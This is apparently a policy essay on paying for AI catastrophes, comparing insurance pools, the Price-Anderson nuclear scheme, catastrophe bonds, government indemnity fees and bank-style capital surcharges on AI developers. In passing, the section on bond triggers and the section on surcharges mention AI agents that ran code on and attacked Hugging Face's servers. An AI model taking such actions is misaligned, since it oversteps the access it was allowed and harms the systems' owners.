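Suppose any of five developers could cause a $100 billion disaster. If each had to post a bond for the full amount, together they would tie up $500 billion. But if two such disasters are very unlikely to happen close together, a common fund of $100 billion would be enough, and each developer could put in $20 billion. Supporters of pooling conclude that no developer should have to carry the largest losses alone.

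The saving disappears if the developers fail together, for instance because their models learned the same fault from the same data. Pooling may also make developers less careful, because each would pay only a fifth of the cost of its own disaster.

### Why insurers are retreating

Many insurers are trying to avoid covering AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley wanted to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*. WR Berkley's exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that a business could lose its cover simply because the person suing it mentioned AI.

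According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told a newspaper that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but couldn't afford a mistake by one developer that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. Ten thousand claims of $1 million each would total $10 billion, at least twenty times what Kalinich thinks insurers could absorb from a single company.

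In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy wording most US commercial insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation), according to National Law Review's *Client Alert*. CSIS counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed to adopt AI exclusions, and cites an April report that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. By November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

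Insurers that can exclude AI may choose not to, and AIG said it had no plans to. Aon estimates that over 90% of the AI risk that insurers carry is still "silent", meaning that their policies neither mention nor exclude AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times (*AI runs into its next big obstacle*). Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October that exclusions would be a "backward step", and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. Evan Greenberg, the chief executive of the insurer Chubb, thinks the industry can handle AI as it has handled other new risks (Hemenway 2026, *Chubb CEO Greenberg*).

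The Marketing AI Institute reports second-hand that Chubb has agreed to cover some AI risks but not "widespread" incidents, in which one model's failure affects many clients. If that is right, Greenberg and Kalinich could both be right, because insurers can learn to price ordinary AI mistakes and still refuse to cover widespread ones.

Developers have trouble buying enough cover for themselves too. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, and Munich Re's policy for model errors pays at most $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it.

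### How the US nuclear scheme works

Private insurers were also unwilling to cover nuclear power on their own in the 1950s, and Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Ordinary US property and liability policies still exclude nuclear accidents, but the Act provides another source of compensation. No such scheme exists for losses that fall under the new AI exclusions.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives the current figures in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The owner of each site buys $500 million of private insurance, for which a site with one reactor paid an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total. If that might not be enough, the owners can owe another 5% per reactor.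 The industry's liability then stops at about $16.3 billion, and Congress decides whether victims get more.

Each reactor owner promises to pay its share after an accident instead of setting the money aside in advance. Owners owe at most $158,026,000 per reactor, with no more than $24,714,000 of that due in any one year (Federal Register, 2023), so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. The yearly limit protects the owners, but the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that it could slow payments to the public.

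For an accident at one reactor, the layers would divide the cost like this:

| Damage to the public | Site's insurance | Bill for each of the 95 reactors | Left for Congress to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $400 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $47 million | Nothing |
| $16 billion | $500 million | $163 million | Nothing |
| $30 billion | $500 million | $166 million | About $14 billion |

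The 2011 Fukushima disaster did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Because it involved three reactors, the US liability limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion, leaving at least $42 billion uncovered. Critics therefore call the cap a subsidy. Supporters reply that victims have an assured source of money, whereas an ordinary lawsuit might take longer or yield nothing.

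No accident has ever required payments from the shared layer. The most expensive US accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the first layer. The scheme's record is good evidence that insurers can pay small claims quickly (they gave evacuated families cash for living expenses), but it doesn't show that the owners of 95 reactors would pay $15 billion.

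Contributions rise with the number of reactors a company owns, but not with the harm each could do. The owner of a reactor near a city owes the same shared payment as the owner of one in open country. The rule for reactors below 100 megawatts is closer to a footprint charge. Owners don't contribute to the shared layer for these reactors, and must carry between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance, depending on the reactor's capacity and how many people live nearby.

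The equal shares also mean that an owner whose carelessness causes an accident pays no more per reactor into the second layer than any other owner. But owners have a reason to watch one another, and they do. Most belong to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its customers, which requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute inspects plants and shares good practice. When one company's chief executive ignored its warnings, the institute took them to the board and the NRC, which led to his removal.

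The nuclear scheme would raise much less from AI developers, because there are so few of them. Five developers paying $158 million each would provide $790 million. To match the nuclear industry's $15 billion, each would have to promise $3 billion.

### Capped liability and compulsory insurance

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) adapts the nuclear scheme to AI. Developers of the most advanced models would be liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The liability would be strict, so victims wouldn't have to prove negligence, and exclusive, so they could claim only against the developer. Liability would also be capped, and developers would have to insure against it.

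Trout wants the insurance to be compulsory for two reasons. The first is that developers are partly judgment-proof, meaning they couldn't pay in full for the largest harms they might cause, so liability alone won't make them careful enough. The second is a "winner's curse", in which the developer that gets ahead is likely to be one that underestimates the danger, since a more worried rival would go more slowly. A compulsory premium makes that developer pay now for a loss it doesn't expect. Compulsion also stops the safest developers from opting out and leaving insurers with only the worst risks.

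Trout argues that a liability cap need not invite recklessness, because bankruptcy already caps what a developer can lose. A cap well above the developer's assets, with insurance to match, would put more at stake than there is now. In the earlier example, a developer with $20 billion of assets faces a 1% chance of doing $100 billion of harm, and a $300 million safety measure would halve that chance. If the law capped the developer's liability at $60 billion and it insured the whole amount, a fair premium, before the insurer's costs and profit, would be $600 million a year. The safety measure would cut the premium to $300 million, saving as much as it costs. The owners would respond as if they had $60 billion at stake, without having to raise that money.

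This works only if the insurer notices the measure and lowers the premium for it. Trout expects insurers to inspect developers and study how failures happen, because disasters are too rare for them to rely on past claims. They would probably have to form a pool to offer enough cover, as the nuclear insurers did, and a single pool would have more reason to pay for safety research than competing insurers would. Nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants, but those engineers know far more about how reactors fail than anyone yet knows about how AI models fail.

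A fair premium would also rise with deployment, up to a point. Each customer in the example adds $100 a year to the expected harm, and so to the premium, until the developer reaches the cap. A developer would reach a $200 billion cap at twenty million customers. After that, it could add customers without paying a higher premium, which is what a footprint surcharge is supposed to prevent. Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful, and treats this as a drawback. But a charge on each new customer is meant to discourage deployment whose harm exceeds its benefit, so doing less is sometimes the right response.

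### A government indemnity with a fee for each training run

Some disasters would be too large for any private insurer. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that the government cover them through a compulsory programme and charge developers in advance. Each developer would pay a fee for every training run above a threshold of "effective compute", the number of calculations multiplied by a factor for how efficiently the training uses them.

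The government would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and experts, including the developers, would answer a yearly survey on how likely it was. If the harm were $1 trillion and the experts put the chance from a given training run at 1 in 10,000, the fee for that risk would be $100 million.

Developers would want the estimate to be low, so Trout would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts what the others will say, and the answers that prove more common than predicted earn the most. If 30% of the experts choose "1 in 1,000" when the group expected only 15% to, that answer earns a reward. In theory, each expert earns the most by answering honestly, as long as most of the others do too. Trout would also consider ignoring a developer's own answer when setting its fee, so that understating the risk could lower only its rivals'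 fees. The method has had few tests, and Trout calls for more.

The fees would help pay for safety research. The government would add to developers' donations under a formula that favours projects with many donors. If four developers each gave a project $1 million, the government would add $12 million, but if one developer gave the whole $4 million, it would add nothing.

A developer pays the fee for training a model, and the amount is the same whether a thousand people or a hundred million use it. Trout criticises the fees the government once charged nuclear plants for its indemnity. Those fees were a fixed multiple of each plant's power output, so they could affect only the decision about how powerful a plant to build. A flat charge per user would have a similar fault, since it would not fall if a developer made its model safer. But developers decide every day how many customers to serve,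 so a charge per user would keep influencing them long after they had paid a fee on training.

A government that promises to pay for disasters may also encourage them. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed schemes can leave the public with the losses and companies with the profits, and might set off a "race to the bottom" in regulation. Trout answers that the public already carries this risk, because no government can credibly promise to refuse help to disaster victims or a vital industry, so the government might as well charge for the protection. That is a good argument for a fee, provided it is high enough. If political pressure kept it low, developers would get a formal guarantee for less than it is worth.

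For human extinction, as Trout acknowledges, the government couldn't pay either, so the fee would be simply a tax on dangerous training runs.

### Selling the risk to investors

Catastrophe bonds already cover some hurricanes and earthquakes. The AI Frontiers article *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (January 2026) proposes them for AI. A developer would set up a separate company only to hold investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a yearly return, called a coupon. If a defined disaster happened, some or all of the money would pay for the damage and the investors would lose it. Otherwise, they would get it back when the bond ended.

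AI bonds pool AI risk with risks outside the industry. An investor who also holds hurricane and earthquake bonds is unlikely to lose on all of them in the same year. But according to the article, an AI disaster would probably also push down AI companies' shares, a drawback that hurricane bonds mostly don't have. It suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares.

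The article estimates the size of the market as follows. It assumes an average yearly loss of 2% of the investors' money. Investors in unfamiliar risks want a large margin, which the article puts at four to six times the expected loss, so the coupon is

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

Five large developers, each paying about $10 million a year, would contribute $50 million a year. Dividing this by 14% gives about $357 million and dividing it by 10% gives $500 million, which the article rounds to a range of $350 million to $500 million of collateral.

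It adds that regulation and growing confidence could raise the total to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, but does not show how it reached these figures. At the same prices, developers would pay between $300 million and $700 million a year. That is five to seven times the expected loss, so many might buy this coverage only if a regulator required it. Trout and colleagues note that catastrophe bonds are only about 0.5% of the cyber insurance market, partly because investors must put up all the money in advance.

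#### When should the bond pay?

A bond could pay when a court awards damages, which would be accurate but slow. The last lawsuit over Three Mile Island ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident, and investors won't want their money stuck for that long.

The bond could instead pay out when something measurable happens, such as an AI system independently gaining access to more than a set amount of resources. Payment would be quick, but the trigger might not match the damage. The agents that ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers might have triggered such a bond without causing a catastrophe, while a model that gave slightly wrong doses to thousands of patients might never trigger it.

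A bond could also pay when AI losses across the whole industry passed a certain level. Nobody would have to decide which developer was to blame, but careful developers would share the cost of careless developers' failures. The article suggests combining methods, so that a measurable event moves the money into a holding account and a court later decides whether to release it.

Whatever the trigger, the investors bear the covered loss instead of the developer, which gives the developer less reason to prevent it. The article's remedy is to tie each developer's coupon to an independent safety score, but the incentive would be small at the proposed size. A developer with $100 million of cover would save $4 million a year if a better score cut its coupon from 14% to 10%, a poor return on a safety measure that costs $300 million.

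The coupon also would not automatically rise as a model gained users, and in the article's estimate each developer pays the same $10 million. A regulator could require more cover from developers with more users. Investors might also ask for a higher return when a model is more widely used, if they could tell how much the risk had grown.

The article argues that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, this would be a sign that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But it might only mean that investors couldn't judge the risk. Trout and colleagues similarly say that bonds can't replace audits and standards, because developers know so much more about their models than investors do.

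### Making rivals pay

Under Friedman's proposal, if a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. It is modeled on state guaranty associations, through which US insurers pay the claims of an insurer that has failed.

Each developer's share would depend on its risk, calculated with a formula that might include its computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI. In the example, the bankrupt developer leaves $80 billion unpaid, and a rival with a 40% share would owe $32 billion. If the rival also had only $20 billion of assets, it would fail too, leaving the others with even more to pay. Price-Anderson avoids such a chain of failures by capping each reactor's payment, but Friedman's outline has no similar cap.

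Revenue rises with deployment, so a developer's contributions would partly reflect how widely its models are used. But the formula sets what a developer pays for other companies' disasters, not its own. If a developer that already can't cover the damage it might cause doubles its customers, its rivals would have to pay for the extra harm it could do.

Friedman sees this as an advantage, because the rivals would have a reason to help pay for safety. The $300 million safety measure saves the developer's owners only $100 million in expected losses, so they won't buy it. But it also saves $400 million for whoever would have to cover the unpaid damages. If four rivals shared those damages equally, each would save $100 million. Three of them could contribute $70 million each and still gain, and so would the developer, which would pay only the remaining $90 million.

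But every rival would prefer to be the fourth, which gains $100 million and pays nothing. The rivals would also have to know that the measure existed and worked, but developers guard their technical secrets closely. Friedman expects developers to agree on safety practices and outside audits, and suggests an exemption from competition law to allow this.

Whether the scheme would make developers less careful depends on when rivals start to pay. If they pay only after the responsible developer has exhausted its own assets, its owners lose the same $20 billion as they would today, so they have no less reason to be careful, and victims recover more. Friedman adds that the cost of any remaining carelessness falls on the AI industry instead of the public, which gives other developers more reason to object to that carelessness.

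Friedman then weakens this safeguard by suggesting that it may sometimes be better to keep a failing developer in business, for example if it is close to an important safety discovery. Rivals might therefore start paying sooner, perhaps through loans the developer must repay. A developer that expected such a rescue would have less to fear from a disaster, and almost any leading developer could claim to be close to such a discovery.

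### Putting the layers together

The July 2026 blueprint by Trout and colleagues combines most of these ideas. Private insurers would cover the first losses from an AI catastrophe. A mutual of frontier developers would provide further cover, as would catastrophe bonds and shared liability, and the government would cover the rest. The proportions in the blueprint's diagram of these layers are illustrative. Trout and colleagues expect private markets to handle disasters costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain.

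Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is in the AI insurance business and would benefit if the market grew as the blueprint recommends. Several other contributors work for insurers or brokers, and some work for OpenAI and Anthropic, though the blueprint says its listed authors don't necessarily agree with all of it.

The mutual would be a non-profit insurer owned by the developers. They would insure one another against catastrophe, pay for safety research that none would fund alone, and put pressure on careless members, as the nuclear mutual does. The nuclear industry can spread a loss over 95 reactors, but if one member of a five-developer mutual had a disaster, only four others could help pay for it.

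The blueprint gives no formula for members' contributions. If contributions were equal, the least-used developer would subsidise the most-used one and might therefore leave a voluntary mutual. Contributions that rose with each member's expected losses would avoid this. They would be close to a footprint surcharge, except that the members would set the rate. Members would probably know more about the risk than a regulator, but they would also share an interest in keeping total contributions low.

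Some of the blueprint's advice would widen the gap in the meantime. It advises insurers to exclude losses they can't yet insure, such as those from failures of the underlying model provider. A business could then buy cover for its own agent's mistakes but not for a fault that hit every user of the model. Trout and colleagues argue that an explicit exclusion at least warns customers, whereas insurers with hidden exposure might all withdraw in a panic after a disaster.

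They prefer Price-Anderson, the nuclear liability scheme, to the US terrorism insurance programme as a model for government cover. They call the terrorism programme a plain subsidy and cite evidence that it has encouraged carelessness, while the nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest profit. But a scheme that has never had a large accident would show a profit even if its fees were far too low.

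CSIS also wants a federal backstop modeled on the nuclear industry's, but would have Congress prepare it now and phase it in, because nobody can responsibly set its size without data on losses. The law would have to define in advance which model failures counted, how large the losses had to be and who would decide. CSIS gives the example of the drug company Merck, which fought its insurers over whether their policies' exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion in losses from a 2017 cyberattack. The dispute lasted until they settled in January 2024.

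## How a surcharge would change what developers do

Four hypothetical developers that differ only in reach and safety show what a surcharge would reward. Each has either 10 million or 20 million customers, and either a 1% or a 0.5% chance per year of a fault that would cost each customer $10,000. The four developers cover every combination. A regulator could charge them a flat $100 a year per customer or the expected harm, which depends on the chance of a fault as well as the number of customers.

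| Developer | Customers | Chance of a fault | Expected harm a year | Fee on reach alone | Fee on reach and risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 10 million | 1% | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Birch | 10 million | 0.5% | $500 million | $1 billion | $500 million |
| Cedar | 20 million | 1% | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Elm | 20 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |

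The $300 million safety measure from the earlier example would make Alder as safe as Birch. Alder would still owe $1 billion under the fee on reach alone, and could save $500 million only by giving up half its customers. Under the other fee, the measure would save Alder $500 million. The fee on reach alone also charges Elm twice as much as Alder for the same expected harm, which is somewhat justified because Elm's worst loss is $200 billion and Alder's is $100 billion.

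A bond rewards safety even if its size depends only on reach, because the developer forfeits it only when something goes wrong. With a bond of $10,000 per customer, Alder and Birch would each pledge $100 billion, but Alder would expect to lose $1 billion of it a year and Birch $500 million. Keeping the money pledged also has a cost, though, and if that cost is 2% of the bond a year, Alder would save $1.5 billion a year by halving its customers and $500 million by halving its risk.

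The bank surcharge is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, so a bank with riskier loans needs more capital at the same systemic-importance score. AI developers have no figure like risk-weighted assets, so a regulator would have to estimate the chance of a fault from tests, audits and past incidents. Developers would then have a reason to lower the estimate instead of improving the model.

Mehta expects this because banks have lowered their risk-weighted assets by choosing favourable assumptions for their internal models. The Basel Committee responded with a floor, so a bank's own models can't bring the total below 72.5% of the standard calculation. If the standard calculation put every developer's chance of a fault at 1%, the same floor would make Birch pay $725 million instead of $500 million. The floor limits the gain from flattering tests, but it also means Alder would save only $275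 million by becoming safer, which is less than the measure costs. Mehta would also publish each developer's own score beside the standard one, so outsiders could see the gap.

### The company pays, not the model

A charge affects an AI system only if it changes how the developer trains, tests or deploys it. A larger bond on OpenAI might have affected the company's earlier choices about tasks, monitoring and barriers between agents, but it would not have changed what the agents did once they were attacking Hugging Face.

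A surcharge would probably most reliably change how developers deploy their models. A developer can spend heavily on training and still leave a harmful disposition in the weights, because nobody knows how to rule one out. But it can bar a payment agent from making large transfers, or release an update to a few customers first. OpenAI found that the software and instructions around a model can cut a dangerous tendency more than a hundredfold, which suggests that such choices matter a great deal.

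If a developer pays for a search for faults and it finds nothing, the developer can't tell whether the model is safe or the tests are poor. The surcharge may then only reduce the number of people who use the model.

### Banks lent less, and borrowers went elsewhere

The best evidence on how companies respond to a surcharge comes from banks. *GSIB Surcharges and Bank Lending* (Favara, Ivanov and Rezende, 2019) compared eight US G-SIBs with 24 other large banks from 2014 to 2017, using confidential records of business loans of $1 million or more. A bank might lend less because its customers want to borrow less, so the paper looked at companies that borrowed from several banks in the same year. For each percentage point of surcharge, a G-SIB cut its loan commitments to a company by about 4% relative to the other banks. The estimated cut was 2% to 3% in comparisons that followed the same bank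 and borrower over time.

Neither the borrowers' total borrowing nor their investment fell. Borrowing held up because they switched to banks with lower surcharges or none. Favara and colleagues caution that these were four years of economic growth, when credit was easy to find. They add that the shift could undermine stability if it moves lending to institutions under looser rules.

Each point of surcharge also lowered the share of borrowers that the G-SIBs rated as high-risk by about two percentage points, and the banks asked for more collateral and guarantees. Some of this was a real reduction in risk, but some may only have been more lenient ratings of the same borrowers. In *The impact of G-SIB identification on bank lending*, Behn and Schramm (2020) studied loans that several banks make jointly and found no effect on the overall supply of credit but a substantial decline in its riskiness.

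It is less clear that capital caused the change, because designation also brings closer supervision. *GSIB status and corporate lending* finds that designation cut joint loans to risky companies by 8%, and attributes this to supervision rather than the surcharge. Those companies also grew more slowly than similar companies that borrowed from other banks, perhaps because risky borrowers find it harder to switch lenders. Favara and colleagues provide some evidence that capital mattered. The US surcharge took effect in four yearly steps from 2016 to 2019, and lending fell as the charge rose, while the banks' scores hardly changed. For AI, if supervision caused most of the change in lending, the EU gives up less than it seems to by supervising developers without a surcharge.

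The surcharge's effect on banks' growth is harder to see. *Effect of the GSIB surcharge on the systemic risk posed by the activities of GSIBs* (Migueis and Peirce, 2025) found only limited evidence that banks grew more slowly when their scores were within about 5% of a threshold, using data on 40 banks from 2013 to 2021. In one calculation, banks close to a higher surcharge increased their holdings of certain securities 18.7 percentage points more slowly, but the effect was not statistically significant in another. The test could miss banks that limited their growth regardless of how close they were to a threshold, so it doesn't contradict the lending results.

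### Smaller on the last day of the year

Banks respond much more visibly to the date of measurement. Ten of the twelve indicators in the original G-SIB score, which carried about 87% of the weight, used figures from the end of the bank's financial year. A bank could therefore lower its score by shrinking for a few days at year-end, a practice known as window dressing.

Behn, Mangiante and colleagues estimated quarterly scores for 97 euro-area banks in *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest* (2019). Banks that had to report their figures cut their scores by about 3 points at year-end, and G-SIBs cut theirs by a further 8. If a G-SIB with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets scored 240 for most of the year, an 11-point cut to 229 would lower its surcharge from 1.5% to 1% and its required capital by $5 billion.

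Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik studied a larger sample of 166 EU banks in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?* (2021). They found that G-SIBs cut their scores at year-end by nearly 20 points on average, and some by more than 70. They estimate that without the year-end fall in scores, three banks would have joined the G-SIB list and ten would have moved into a higher bucket in at least one year. These thirteen banks avoided more than €31 billion of capital requirements. They accept that taxes and deposit insurance contributions could explain part of the fall, since some of these also depend on year-end figures.

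Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, separated the surcharge from these other causes. They followed 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions from 2010 to 2022 and compared banks just below a threshold, which had the most to gain, with the rest. The two groups behaved alike until the surcharge began in 2016, when the banks just below a threshold started to trim significantly more. The G-SIB rule accounts for about €30 trillion of the year-end fall in the face value of derivatives, nearly half the total. Pliszka and Schlam, in *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, found that G-SIBs cut certain exposures at year-end, and increased them again in the new year, about twice as strongly as other banks.

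Developers could do something similar. If the surcharge depended on the number of agents running on 31 December, a developer could postpone large jobs until January. If it depended on registered users, the developer could delete dormant accounts. Yearly totals or averages would make this much harder. Garcia and colleagues consider the two bank indicators that already use yearly volumes less prone to trimming, and a yearly count of tokens would have the same advantage.

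The bank results are a better guide to how developers would respond than to how strongly they would respond. Money from one bank works as well as money from another, but a business that has built its software around one model must test a replacement before switching. AI customers would therefore probably move less readily than borrowers did. The lending studies also do not show that the surcharge prevented any bank failures. Favara and colleagues say their analysis provides almost no evidence on whether the surcharge makes the financial system more stable.

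### Would customers spread out?

Supporters of a surcharge hope it would spread customers across more models. A rate that rises with a developer's number of customers would do this. If developers paid $100 a year for each of their first ten million customers and $150 for each one after that, a smaller rival could undercut Elm by $50 a year on each new customer. A flat fee of $100 would give the rival no such advantage, since every developer would pay the same for a new customer. The Financial Services Forum complains that the bank surcharge penalises banks that lend more and grow, but regulators intended roughly that effect.

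The effect on harm depends on where the customers go. If five million customers left Elm for Alder, each developer would have fifteen million, and the largest possible loss at a single developer would fall from $200 billion to $150 billion. But Alder's model is twice as likely to fail, so expected harm would rise by $250 million a year. If both models had learned the same fault from the same data, the move would not change the customers' total loss of $300 billion. Under a fee that included the risk of failure, Elm would pay $50 per customer and Alder $100.

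Opponents argue that a surcharge would protect the leaders, because they can raise money most cheaply. Take the first section's illustrative bond of $1 billion plus $500 million for each ten million users, and suppose that a newcomer pays 15% a year to finance it while an established developer pays 5%:

| Developer | Bond | Yearly cost per user | Yearly cost per user without the basic $1 billion |
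|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer with 1 million users | $1.05 billion | $157.50 | $7.50 |
| Leader with 100 million users | $6 billion | $3 | $2.50 |

Nearly all of the newcomer's disadvantage comes from the basic requirement. Without it, the newcomer would still pay three times as much per user because its financing costs more.

Banks may show the same effect. Migueis and Peirce cite a 2022 study by Goel and co-authors in which less profitable banks shrank in response to higher surcharges, while profitable banks continued to grow in systemic importance. A surcharge meant to restrain the leaders might therefore remove their weaker rivals first.

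Mehta warns of rules that only large laboratories can afford to follow, and would offset this with lighter requirements for small developers, supervised trials for startups and grants for non-profit developers. The simplest protection is to charge nothing below a high threshold, as the bank rule does. The surcharge should then rise in small steps, or developers will stop growing just short of the threshold. If thresholds are based on capability, laboratories may also hurry to cross them before stricter rules arrive, or hide their progress. Mehta would reduce this temptation by using past averages and gradual increases.

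If the aim is to spread customers across developers, the surcharge needs a high exemption and a rate that rises with size. Without the exemption, the opponents are probably right.

### Would a place on the list mean a rescue?

An official list of systemically important developers might lead lenders to expect a government rescue if one of them failed, as lenders did with large banks. The developers' owners would then have less to fear from failure.

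People began to think OpenAI was too big to fail before it was on any list, so a list would strengthen that belief rather than create it. In 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, raised the idea of a "federal backstop" in a newspaper interview, as Leicht recounts in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*. David Sacks, who led AI policy at the White House, ruled out a bailout, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed away from the idea. Leicht argues that OpenAI gains less from an actual bailout than from the impression that it is too big to fail, which reassures investors and makes politicians reluctant to withdraw their support for the industry.

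In 2026 Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked whether AI was becoming another sector that was too big to fail, according to The Next Web's *A Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming ‘too big to fail’*. He was worried about the scale of investment, not harm by models. The article puts the largest technology companies' commitments to AI spending at nearly $2.4 trillion, and describes chipmakers, cloud companies and developers that invest in one another. A surcharge on deployment would be a poor response to this danger, because a developer with few users would pay almost nothing even if its debts were large enough to bring down its lenders.

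Leicht doubts that a bailout would happen. Governments have rescued companies to save jobs, as with the US carmakers in 2008 and 2009, or for their strategic value, as with Lockheed in 1971. OpenAI employs few people, and a crash would weaken the claim that its technology is indispensable. Other companies could take over its data centres, and a bailout would be unpopular because the industry is. These are good reasons, but Leicht also finds it hard to see how the rest of the industry could survive OpenAI's failure, and governments change their minds about bailouts when one company's failure threatens a whole industry.

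A capital requirement could lose its effect if owners expect a rescue. In the earlier example, owners with $60 billion at stake buy the $300 million safety measure because it saves them $300 million a year in expected losses. If they think there is an even chance that a rescue would leave their stake untouched, the measure saves them only $150 million a year, and they won't buy it. They would keep the incentive to buy it if a rescue wiped out their stake and protected only customers and lenders, or if the developer had to forfeit a bond before any rescue began.

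The evidence from banks is encouraging but incomplete. The Financial Stability Board (2021) concluded that the reforms since the financial crisis had made large banks more resilient and easier to close, with net benefits to society, and that markets appeared to find the reforms credible. It evaluated the surcharge together with other reforms, including closer supervision and new procedures for failing banks, so its findings don't show how much the surcharge contributed. The board also publishes the list of G-SIBs, so it was partly assessing its own work.

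The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, discussed the same evaluation's 2020 draft in *Did Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms Work Globally?* (2020). The post notes that the hidden subsidy in large banks' borrowing costs had fallen since the reforms, but only to about its level before the crisis. *Twelve years after the financial crisis*, a response to the draft, argues that important gaps remain in the plans for closing a bank that operates in several countries and in the arrangements for who would fund the closure. Lenders may well keep expecting rescues until governments show that they can manage without them.

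The list of designated AI developers would therefore need to come with plans for failure. Mehta borrows the idea of a bank's "living will", a plan for winding up the bank, and would require developers to prepare for shutting down or retiring a dangerous model safely. Writing the plan would also reveal which services depend on the model. If a hospital could move to another model within a day, a government would have less reason to save the developer. Without such a plan, designation would do little more than show investors which companies the government is afraid to lose.

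### Copies nobody counts

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a copy and run it. Nobody knows how many people use these open-weight models, and the number of downloads is a poor substitute for the number of users. At the illustrative rate of $500 million per ten million users, counting each download as one user would add $50 million to the bond if a million hobbyists each downloaded the model. It would add only $50 if a cloud company downloaded the model once and served ten million people, when the right amount would be $500 million.

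The case for charging developers rests on their control over the model, so it is also weaker for those that publish their weights. They can't withdraw a faulty copy or restrict what an agent may do with it. People who download the weights can change them, so the copies may become less alike and less likely to fail together. Mehta would exempt small and open-source projects from heavy compliance requirements.

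An open-weight model can come from a large company. Many people will run it unchanged, with every fault that training left in it, and nobody can recall it. Exempting open-weight models completely would also reward a developer for publishing its weights just as its model became important enough to incur the surcharge.

Charging companies that host open-weight models for customers would cover part of the gap. These companies know how much their customers use a model, and they can fix it or switch it off. Copies on private machines would still go uncounted. For those copies, the regulator can influence the developer only before publication, through testing or a one-off charge based on what the model can do, since nobody can know then how widely it will be used.

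### Developers abroad

A country can require a bond from any developer that sells there, wherever the developer is based. If the developer is foreign, a bond in a local bank has an advantage over capital, because a court may be unable to seize assets kept overseas.

National surcharges would still undercount worldwide reach. Suppose a developer has ten million customers in each of three countries, and the rate is again $100 for each of the first ten million and $150 for each one after that. A single regulator counting all thirty million would charge $4 billion a year. Three regulators that each counted only their own residents would charge $1 billion each, or $3 billion in total, although one fault could affect all thirty million customers at once. The bank rule avoids this with a worldwide score that each country's regulator applies.

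Mehta expects uneven rules to create havens for developers, and proposes common minimum standards, mutual recognition between regulators, and export controls to discourage countries from staying out. Mehta thinks agreement among the US, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would help a lot. Such an agreement would not stop a developer with no customers in those places from running agents that reach computers there over the internet. Mehta assumes that the major laboratories will comply, and leaves other tools, such as controls on chips and computing power, to deal with those that refuse.

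## Could a developer ever post enough?

A surcharge can work only if developers can find the money, and how much they need depends on its purpose.

### What the money is for

To compensate everyone, the money must equal the loss, *L*. If a fault costs a million businesses $10,000 each, the developer needs $10 billion.

To deter misconduct, the money need only make it unprofitable. Suppose a developer discovers a fault and hides it, because withdrawing the model would cost $200 million in profit. If there is a 10% chance that a regulator or court will catch the developer and make it pay, it must stand to lose $2 billion, since 10% of $2 billion cancels out the gain. The general formula is

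*G* / *p*

where *G* is the gain from misconduct and *p* is the probability of getting caught and having to pay.

To correct the incentive at the margin, a charge must equal the expected harm that each further deployment adds. If *E*(*n*) is the expected harm per year from *n* instances, the charge for the next one is

*E*(*n* + 1) − *E*(*n*)

With a 1% chance per year of a fault that costs $10,000 per instance, this is $100.

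The sums for one hypothetical developer grow as follows:

| Instances | Enough to compensate | Enough to deter | Yearly charge at $100 per instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 million | $2 million | $100,000 |
| 10,000 | $100 million | $20 million | $1 million |
| 100,000 | $1 billion | $200 million | $10 million |
| 1 million | $10 billion | $2 billion | $100 million |

The table uses a gain of $200 per instance for hiding the fault, however many instances there are. This may overstate or understate the gain. Skipping a safety test saves the same amount whether a thousand businesses use the model or a million. But if hiding the fault helps the developer dominate its market, the gain could grow faster than the number of instances.

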